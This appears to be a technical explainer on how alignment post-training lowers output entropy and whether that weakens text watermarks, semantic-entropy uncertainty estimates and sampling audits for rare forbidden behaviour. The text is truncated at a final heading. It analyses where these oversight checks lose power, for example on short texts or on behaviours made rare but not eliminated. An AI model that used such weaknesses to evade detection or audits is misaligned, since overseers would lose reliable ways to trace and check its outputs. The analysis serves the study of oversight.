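# Does alignment training that narrows a model's outputs weaken watermarks, uncertainty estimates and sampling audits?

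## What post-training changes, and which checks depend on random sampling

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

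Several checks on language models use this randomness. A text watermark hides a signal in the random choices, and anyone with the secret key can look for it later. Some uncertainty estimates compare several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Some audits sample many outputs to find what a model does occasionally as well as what it usually does.

After a model's first round of training, developers usually train it further before release to make it helpful and safe, and this tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, few word choices are available to carry a watermark, and methods that compare repeated answers have little variation to measure. The narrowing may not be large enough to matter, and its effect may differ between watermarks, uncertainty estimates and sampling audits.

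### How a model picks the next word

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

To get each factor, the model computes a score $u_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature, written $t$, is a number that divides the scores first:

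$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}.$$

At $t=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the sentence opening "The weather today was cold and" as an illustration in its explainer *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "overcast" 60%, "grey" 30% and "damp" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at a temperature of 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "overcast" approaches 100% and the randomness disappears.

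Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales what is left. With $p=0.9$, this removes "damp" and gives "overcast" a probability of two thirds and "grey" one third. An older method, top-k, always keeps the same number of tokens, whereas the top-p set grows when many continuations are reasonable and shrinks when one stands out.

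Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p after examining GPT-2's output under other sampling and search methods. Searching for highly probable continuations produced loops, including one that repeated the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works. Discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. Some of the randomness in a raw model is therefore error not worth keeping, and the same may be true of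 some of the variety that later training removes.

Whoever runs a model can offset a loss of randomness by raising the temperature, but outsiders increasingly can't. The reference for OpenAI's programming interface, *Create chat completion*, lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and a top-p setting, both with a default of 1, and an option to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all of these from a request whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic likewise does not let users set top-p on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error. Outside researchers can still ask these models the same question repeatedly, but the company's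 settings limit how much the answers vary.

### The stages of post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, and it usually combines some of the following.

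- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict those responses.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training raises the probability of responses that score well with this second model. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point.
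- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** This method uses the same sort of comparisons without the second model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one directly.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** A program checks the output, for instance whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and training makes the outputs that pass more probable.

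Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, shows how developers combine the stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions saved at different points in training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct line followed the same order with different data, drawn from more sources. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. With saved versions from every stage, researchers can investigate which stage removed the variety.

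Developers teach models manners and caution mostly through RLHF and DPO. RLVR rewards correct mathematics and working code, and SFT data mixes all of these. If most of the narrowing came from RLVR, it would be odd to call it a drawback of alignment training.

In post-training, developers typically train only on the assistant's side of a conversation (G. and Lindsey, 2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*). Post-training could therefore change the model's probabilities much more when the model is writing its own reply than when it is reading someone else's words.

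### Three checks on one chatbot

Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, contrast asking a chatbot "Where is Mount Whitney?" with asking it for a dreamy haiku about the John Muir Trail in California. If the haiku is replaced with a 500-word story, the two requests can serve as examples for all three checks.

When two words would both fit, such as "overcast" and "grey", a language model ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic describes a watermarking method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, that uses a secret key and the few preceding words to make the choice instead. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi rather than rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out where they came from.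 Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026.

Each word choice can add to the evidence that a text is watermarked. In a hypothetical scheme much cruder than any real one, a key dictates each of a text's fifty-fifty choices. Text written without the key matches each choice half the time, so its chance of matching all of twenty choices is one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A detector that requires twenty matches therefore has a tiny false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags). A five-hundred-word story offers far more than twenty choices, but "Mount Whitney is in California" offers perhaps three, and unmarked text would match all three one time in eight. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next,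 so the watermark has no choice to influence. European rules partly allow for this problem. The EU code of practice excludes text of under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's coverage of Claude's watermark.

Unlike the first check, the second works better on the factual question than on the story. If the chatbot is asked the question about Mount Whitney ten times and all ten answers, though worded differently, place the mountain in California, that is some reason to believe them. If four answers give California, three Nevada and three Colorado, the model is probably guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. It is meant to detect confabulations,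 which they define as answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes the symptom similarly, as incompatible answers to one factual query in separate samples. The method needs no retraining, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, presents it as a usable safety gate for hospitals. It doesn't help with the story, because ten different stories are no sign that any of them is wrong. It also misses an error that the model repeats every time.

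A sampling audit draws many responses to look for behaviour that appears only sometimes. The auditor might ask for the story thousands of times and count how often it contains material the developer forbids, or count how often the answer about Mount Whitney is false. If a response has probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a response with a one-in-a-thousand probability, a hundred draws give about a 10% chance of catching it, and three thousand give about 95%. Developers already report results from broadly similar audits, though these don't necessarily repeat a single prompt many times. For example, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its other models using a misaligned behaviour score from an automated audit.

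### The argument, and how it could fail

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how unpredictable a draw is. With that word, the worry fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Post-training lowers a model's entropy.
2. Each check gains its power from some kind of entropy.
3. The entropy that post-training removes is of that kind, and the loss is large enough to matter.
4. Therefore post-training undermines the checks.

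The argument depends on what "entropy" refers to, which can be the next token, the whole response or the response's meaning. A drop in one does not guarantee a comparable drop in another. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each of the three checks, and it could fail for one check and still hold for another.

Premise 1 would be false if post-trained models were as varied as base models under the same sampling settings. The settings must match because a base model at temperature 1 and an assistant at temperature 0.6 would differ even if training had changed nothing. Karouzos and colleagues therefore drew 16 outputs per prompt from every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. This isolates the effect of training, but it also makes the base model's outputs less varied than they would be at the recommended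 temperature, so the comparison probably understates the gap that users of the two models would notice. The premise could also hold in some contexts and fail in others, so G. and Lindsey measured entropy separately on assistant turns, user turns and ordinary web text. A drop confined to the assistant's replies would still matter, because all three checks examine those replies.

Premise 2 seems safest for watermarks, at least for schemes like Anthropic's that act only on the choice of words, because they can leave no signal where the model has no choice. It is weaker for uncertainty estimates, which could use the probabilities themselves or the model's own statement of how sure it is, neither of which requires ten different answers. (Outsiders may not have the probabilities, as the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra show.) For audits the premise may be false, since a model that always gave the same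 response to the same prompt would be the easiest to audit, with one draw revealing everything. Training could still hurt an audit by making a bad response rare without eliminating it. If the response's probability falls to one in 100,000, three thousand draws have only a 3% chance of finding it, while a service that handles a million such requests a day will still produce it about ten times daily. But the response is also a hundred times rarer than in the one-in-a-thousand case, which is presumably what the training was meant to achieve.

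Premise 3 is the most vulnerable of the three, and the first thing to check is which kind of entropy is involved. A watermark can use the choice between "overcast" and "grey", but an uncertainty score that groups answers by meaning ignores it. If training left a model with many ways to phrase a reply but only one thing to say, the watermark would still work but the uncertainty score would stop varying. To detect this, Karouzos and colleagues measure variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences, and variety of meaning by comparing numerical representations of whole responses.

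The effect on a watermark also depends on the text's length. In the crude fifty-fifty scheme, a story with two hundred free choices can lose half of them and its watermark will still be unmistakable. If a paragraph with twenty loses half, its watermark is no longer unmistakable, because ten matches happen by chance in about one text in a thousand. A short factual answer had almost no entropy even before post-training, so post-training isn't the reason it can't hold a watermark.

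The lost variety may also have been mostly errors. Karouzos and colleagues test for this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety across all outputs, then across only the correct ones. If variety falls in the first measure but not the second, the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The test can't show whether this happened with stories, because a story has no correct version.

The effect on the uncertainty score depends on which answer gains probability. Suppose a base model, asked ten times for the year of the first ascent of Mount Whitney, answers 1873 five times, 1864 three times and 1871 twice. The right year is 1873. If training leads the model to answer 1873 all ten times, the disagreement disappears because the model no longer makes the error, and the check loses nothing useful. But training might instead lead it to answer 1871 all ten times. The entropy would again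 be zero, so the score would no longer indicate that the answer might be wrong. Both outcomes are equally bad for the watermark, because the choice of year can no longer carry part of the signal.

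## Shannon entropy, min-entropy and the entropy of meanings

Whether a model has lost entropy can depend on which formula a researcher uses. Two invented distributions over the responses to one question show why. Distribution A is uniform over $2^{21}$ responses, about two million. Distribution B puts half its probability on one response and spreads the other half evenly over $2^{40}$ others, about a trillion. A and B have the same Shannon entropy, the standard measure of randomness. But when asked the question repeatedly, a model that follows B will often give the same reply several times in a row, while a model that follows A will almost never do so.

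### The Rényi family

The surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A certain outcome has no surprise, heads on a fair coin has one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a bit is about 0.69 nats.) Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a draw:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

In A, every response has a probability of $2^{-21}$ and a surprise of 21 bits, so the average is 21 bits. In B, the common response has a surprise of 1 bit, and each rare response has a probability of $2^{-41}$ and a surprise of 41 bits. Half of all draws give the common response and half give a rare one, so the average is again 21 bits.

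Min-entropy is the surprise of the likeliest outcome alone:

$$H_\infty(p)=-\log_2 \max_i p_i.$$

Min-entropy is 21 bits for A and 1 bit for B. It measures the surprise of the most likely outcome, which is the least surprising one, while Shannon entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes, so min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy. The two are equal only when all possible outcomes are equally likely, as in A. The gap between them has no upper limit. If B had $2^{1000}$ rare responses, its Shannon entropy would be 501 bits and its min-entropy would still be 1 bit.

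Min-entropy matters most to someone trying to guess the outcome. Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation*, note that it is central to cryptography, where a source of random numbers with one very likely value may be insecure even if its average uncertainty is large. If a secret key were drawn from B, an attacker would get it on the first guess half the time.

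Collision entropy, $-\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that two independent draws are identical. For A that probability is $2^{-21}$, which gives 21 bits. For B it is a quarter, plus a negligible amount from the rare responses, which gives 2 bits.

All three belong to a family that carries the name of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

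$$H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

Shannon entropy is the limit as the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, collision entropy is the case $\alpha = 2$, and min-entropy is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. A higher order gives likely outcomes more weight, so the entropy of a given distribution never increases as the order rises.

| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 21 bits | 21 bits |
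| 2 (collision) | 21 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 21 bits | 1.25 bits |
| $\infty$ (min-entropy) | 21 bits | 1 bit |

### When several draws agree

The orders in between have a practical use. The probability that $k$ independent draws all produce response $i$ is $p_i^k$. The draws can't all be one response and also all be another, so the probability that they agree on some response is the sum of these terms, and rearranging the definition of $H_k$ turns it into an entropy:

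$$\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ draws agree}]=\sum_i p_i^k=2^{-(k-1)H_k(p)}.$$

A test that asks a model the same question $k$ times and checks whether all the answers match therefore depends on the Rényi entropy of order $k$, not on Shannon entropy. Five draws from A all agree with probability $2^{-84}$, while five draws from B all agree about one time in 32.

The rate of agreement also nearly determines $M$, the probability of the most likely response. The sum above is at least $M^k$, because that is one of its terms, and at most $M^{k-1}$, because each $p_i^k$ is at most $M^{k-1}p_i$ and the $p_i$ add up to one. Adibi and Krysta use this argument to show that no Rényi entropy of order above 1 is lower than min-entropy. If five responses all agree half the time, the most likely response has a probability between 84% and 87%.

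Suppose post-training turned A into B. Shannon entropy would not change, but the chance of five identical replies would rise from practically nothing to one in 32. Watermarking would become easier in the rare replies, which would have 41 bits of surprise instead of 21, but half of all replies would have only one bit, far too little to hold a detectable signal. Real training is unlikely to keep Shannon entropy exactly constant, but a researcher who reports only the average surprise cannot rule out a change of this sort.

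Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, deal with this by looking at one response at a time. They call the surprise of the model's actual response its empirical entropy. The average of this value over many responses is the Shannon entropy, and its smallest possible value is the min-entropy. The simplest version of their watermark assumes high min-entropy, so every possible response must be improbable, a condition that A could meet but B could not. Their full scheme drops this assumption and guarantees detection only for responses whose own empirical entropy is high enough, which under B would be half of them.

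### Tokens, responses and meanings

So far each response has been a single draw, but a model writes one token at a time. Token-level entropy is the entropy of the next token given the text so far, and response-level entropy is that of the whole reply. For Shannon entropy, a chain rule connects them. If $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ are the tokens of the reply and $x$ is the prompt,

$$H(Y_1,\dots,Y_N\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}H(Y_t\mid x,Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

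The rule holds because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its surprise is the sum of its token surprises. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each term on the right is an average over all the beginnings the model might have written.

B could arise if the model opens with "Sure" half the time and "Well" the other half. After "Sure", the rest of the reply is fixed. After "Well", there are forty more even two-way choices. The first token contributes 1 bit and the later ones contribute 40 bits half the time, an average of 20, for a total entropy of 21 bits. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the sum of the token entropies along a particular response its realized entropy. Here it is 1 bit for the "Sure" reply and 41 bits for any "Well" reply, so no reply has the average value of 21.

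Min-entropy has no such rule, so the min-entropies of tokens can't be added up to give the min-entropy of a response. In the same example, the token-level min-entropies also add up to 21 bits on average, but the min-entropy of the response is 1 bit. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that on routine tasks, the most likely token has a probability of at least one half in more than 90% of the next-token distributions of Llama and Mistral models. Most single tokens therefore have a min-entropy of at most 1 bit, but that alone doesn't determine how often the model repeats a whole response.

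Many tokens have far less than one bit of entropy, but the total can be large in a long reply. A could be the distribution of a 210-token reply with an even two-way choice at every tenth token and no choice anywhere else, which averages 0.1 bits per token. The branching factor, which Yang and colleagues define as the exponential of the average entropy per token, would be $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07. Later measurements of post-trained models use this number. Even with only 1.07 effective choices per token, the model can write about two million different replies, and a 2,100-token reply at the same rate would have 210 bits of entropy.

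The entropy per token can fall while the entropy of the whole response rises. If a base model writes 50 tokens at 1 bit each and its post-trained version writes 500 at 0.2 bits each, the entropy per token falls by four fifths but the total doubles. After training, a watermark detector has twice as much entropy to work with if it receives the whole reply, but only a fifth as much if it receives a 50-token excerpt. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) discusses how length also affects uncertainty scores. Longer sentences tend to add more to response-level entropy, whether or not the model is less sure of their content. Dividing by length removes this effect, but it assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and longer answers are sometimes more uncertain.

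Meaning-level entropy ignores differences of wording. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). As three separate responses these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. Merging can never raise the entropy, because the response determines its meaning and the chain rule then gives

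$$H(\text{response})=H(\text{meaning})+H(\text{response}\mid\text{meaning}).$$

The last term is the entropy of the paraphrases, and it can account for all of the total entropy. If A's two million responses were all ways of writing that Mount Whitney is in California, meaning-level entropy would be zero, while token-level entropy would not change. Five replies would then practically never match word for word, even though they all meant the same thing. With B, the result depends on what the trillion rare responses mean. Meaning-level entropy is zero if they all repeat the common answer, 1 bit if they all give one rival answer, and 21 bits if each has a different meaning.

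Farquhar and colleagues found real cases of both kinds. When asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, Llama 2 Chat worded its answer differently each time but always named the industrial sector. An entropy over exact wordings wrongly flagged this as a confabulation, and semantic entropy did not. Semantic entropy was misleadingly high for a question about the launch date of BSkyB's digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the grouping step counted these compatible answers as different meanings. Unlike the other two levels, meaning-level entropy depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

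### Why small samples give too low a figure

An outsider usually has to estimate entropy from a handful of replies. The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, uses each reply's share of the sample as its probability. Ten draws from A will almost certainly be ten different replies, each with a share of one tenth. The estimate is then $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, which is the most that ten draws can give, while the true figure is 21. Ten draws from B will typically contain the common reply five times and five rare ones once each, which gives an estimate of 2.2 bits. The method assigns zero probability to every reply missing from the sample, and those replies may account for most of the entropy.

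This shortfall can distort comparisons between models because it is larger for the more varied one. A uniform distribution over a thousand responses has 10 bits of entropy, less than half as much as A, but ten draws from it will also usually give an estimate of 3.3 bits. A study with few samples could therefore miss a large loss of response-level variety.

The problem is milder for meanings, because most questions have only a few plausible answers, but it remains. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared plug-in estimates from the usual ten samples with an estimate from a hundred samples that also used the model's probabilities. The plug-in estimates were too low on average. They borrowed corrections from ecologists, who have the same problem when counting species. The proportion of observations that appear only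 once in a sample estimates the total probability of everything not yet seen. For the ten draws from B this gives one half, which is correct. The Chao–Shen entropy estimator, which builds on this proportion, raises the figure from 2.2 bits to 3.2. That is still far below 21, because the unseen half of the probability could be spread over ten responses or a trillion. McCabe and colleagues' own variant, which also uses how similar the sampled answers are in meaning, had a lower error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. For Mistral on one set of questions, it halved the mean squared error from 1.37 to 0.68.

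Researchers who have the model's probabilities can get a better estimate by averaging the surprises of the sampled replies. For A, one draw gives exactly 21 bits. For B, each draw gives either 1 or 41 bits, and the average of ten is typically off by about 6 bits. But this estimate too usually comes out low when most of the entropy lies in rare replies. If B's common reply had a probability of 99%, the entropy would be 0.48 bits, but nine times in ten a sample of ten would contain no rare reply and the estimate would be about 0.01 bits. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem for short replies by computing the entropy over all the candidate tokens at each step, including those the model didn't choose. In the example, this would recover the 0.08 bits at the choice between "Sure" and "Well", but not the 0.4 bits that come after "Well".

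The number of draws needed depends on the order of the entropy. For a distribution over $m$ outcomes, in the worst case and up to a constant factor, estimating Shannon entropy to a fixed accuracy takes $m/\log m$ draws, and collision entropy takes $\sqrt m$. Min-entropy takes $m\log m$, as Adibi and Krysta proved, correcting an earlier claim that $m/\log m$ was enough. For A's two million outcomes, leaving out the constants, this is about 144,000 draws for Shannon entropy, 1,450 for collision entropy and 30 million for min-entropy. Collision entropy takes so few because $n$ draws contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair is a separate chance to see a match. Counting matches also works for other whole-number orders, but not for the orders in between. *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that order 2 therefore takes far fewer samples than order 2.001. Wang (2026),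 in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, has since worked out the exact rates for those in-between orders. Agreement tests always have a whole-number order, so they take relatively few draws.

### Finding the likeliest response

Min-entropy can sometimes be estimated from few samples. If the most likely response has probability $M$, Adibi and Krysta show that about $1/M$ draws, times a logarithmic factor, are enough. A few dozen draws will therefore show that a model follows B. Sampling fails when even the most likely response is rare, as it may well be for long replies, and the only way to find the min-entropy is then to search for that response.

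Exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ possible replies of length $T$, and modern vocabularies have well over a hundred thousand tokens, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) notes. That paper proposes the min-entropy of the response as an uncertainty score and approximates it by greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step. The score is then the sum of the token-level min-entropies along that one path, as the formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows. It can never be lower than the true min-entropy, but it can be much higher. Suppose B's model opened with "Well" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49%. Greedy decoding would take "Well", end up at one of the trillion rare replies and give a score of 41 bits, when the true min-entropy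 is just over 1 bit.

In machine translation, searches for a model's most likely output often fail. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search and compared it with beam search, which keeps a number of promising partial sentences at each step. Even when it kept 100, beam search missed the most likely translation in most cases. For more than half the sentences, the most likely translation was empty. Sampling did not reliably find even beam search's output. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that, when the model had little training data and the text was of an unfamiliar kind, a thousand samples contained that output for only 5% to 8% of the sentences.

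The same problem occurs in language models. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) extended the exact search to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and to two versions fine-tuned for chat and instructions, and *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most likely outputs of LLaMA models are still often empty. An empty reply with a probability of one in a thousand would keep the min-entropy at or below 10 bits, even if the other replies were long and had hundreds of bits of surprisal each. A low min-entropy for whole responses can therefore result from an empty reply that users rarely see.

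### Which entropy each check uses

Audits depend less on any kind of entropy than the other checks do. An auditor who drew five identical replies from B would see no sign of the trillion others, and how often that happens depends on the Rényi entropy of order 5. But the chance of catching a forbidden behaviour depends only on its total probability. If the behaviour appears in one reply in a thousand, the chance of catching it is the same whether a single reply has the whole 0.1% probability or about two thousand of A's equally likely replies share it.

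| Check | Level | Kind of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the choice of words | Tokens, added up over the response | Empirical entropy of that response (Shannon entropy on average, min-entropy at worst) |
| Semantic entropy | Meaning | Shannon entropy |
| Whether $k$ answers agree | Response or meaning | Rényi entropy of order $k$ |
| Score from the likeliest response | Response | Min-entropy |
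| Audit for a rare behaviour | Response, sorted by behaviour | None directly; the probability of the behaviour |

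## How far post-training narrows a model's outputs, and why

The argument against the three checks assumes that post-training lowers a model's entropy. For preference training, a short calculation shows why entropy should fall, and how far it would fall if training reached its goal. Real models usually do lose entropy when measured, but the size of the loss, the training stage that causes it and the kind of variety lost differ between models.

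### The optimum of preference training

RLHF assigns a reward $r(y)$ to each response $y$ and raises the average reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of new to old probability over the new model's responses. With $\pi$ for the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, training maximises

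$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if they are the same. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$.

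To see what this does to variety, suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters prefers A. Reward models usually assume that $p$ depends on the reward gap through the Bradley–Terry formula, under which $r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The odds of A against B in the trained model are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

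If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the reference model gives each response equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of choosing A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. That is a probability of 98%. The entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, and the chance that ten draws all agree rises from 1 in 512 to 84%.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a version of this result and reports that $\beta$ typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds in the example would be about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1. The model would give A 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it, only at $\beta=1$.

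They blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reward term and say the penalty limits the collapse. (Mode collapse is the usual name for a model's concentration on a few kinds of output when others would be acceptable.) Their account is better, because without any penalty the optimum would put all the probability on A. The penalty even includes a bonus for randomness. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the KL divergence amounts to adding the model's Shannon entropy and the average log probability that the reference model gives its responses. At the usual values of $\beta$, the bonus is too small to preserve the raters' proportions. That paper also concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no response with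 a nonzero reference probability ends up with exactly zero. This is true, but it guarantees little diversity, since even odds of $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 satisfy the condition.

DPO has the same effect without a reward model. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the comparisons directly. To reproduce a 60% preference at $\beta=0.1$, it has to multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by the same factor of 58.

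Whether amplifying a majority is a fault depends on why raters disagree. According to Slocum and colleagues, raters disagree in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and much of the disagreement is probably random error. If the 40% who chose B made a mistake, a model that gives A 98% of the time does what a majority vote would do. If they had different tastes or politics, the model has removed nearly all trace of a large minority's preference from its outputs.

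### Ties, familiar text and the drift during training

A watermark based on word choice needs places where several words are about equally good, and the formula predicts less narrowing there. If raters split exactly evenly, the odds don't change, whatever $\beta$ is. A split of 51% to 49% raises the favoured word's probability from 50% to 60% at $\beta=0.1$, and to 98% at $\beta=0.01$. The optimal model would therefore nearly always choose one of two synonyms only if the penalty is very weak or the majority is clear, although Slocum and colleagues suggest it would do so even when people hardly care which is used.

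Raters may seldom be indifferent, though. *Verbalized Sampling* finds a systematic preference for familiar text in preference datasets, which it calls typicality bias, and attributes much of mode collapse to it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the pattern as a preference for responses that are already likely under base models, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

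Even a slight preference for familiar text is enough to narrow the outputs. Suppose familiarity adds $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward. The optimum then contains the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\gamma/\beta}$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole responses. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, this squares every reference probability, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. Yet raters with this bias would choose a response only 56% of the time over an equally good one that was a tenth as likely under the reference model. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from the raters' preferences rather than sampling error.

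Verifiable rewards raise a different problem, because every correct solution earns the same reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed that under common settings the optimal distribution is concentrated in one region, so even a perfectly trained model would lack diversity. This is partly because the optimum weights each output by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.01 shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000. When rewards are equal, the exponential cancels and the optimum keeps any imbalance in the reference model. If a base model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, the optimum has the same nine-to-one ratio, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the KL penalty doesn't change it. They also found that reversing the direction of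 the KL divergence doesn't by itself protect variety, although many researchers expected it to.

The route to the optimum can make matters worse. In a simplified model of training without a penalty, Sinha and colleagues show that the probabilities of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer half the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the commoner one has the larger product, 0.10 against 0.06, and pulls ahead although the rewards are equal. The drift slows as mistakes become rare, because the advantages shrink toward zero. In a test on a grid with four equally good corners, a standard reinforcement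 learning method still put most of its probability on one of them.

None of this applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty. SFT narrows a model's outputs if the example responses are narrow, for instance because one or two other models wrote them all. Most theoretical work concerns preference training and reinforcement learning, but SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in several of the measured pipelines.

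### Fewer choices per token

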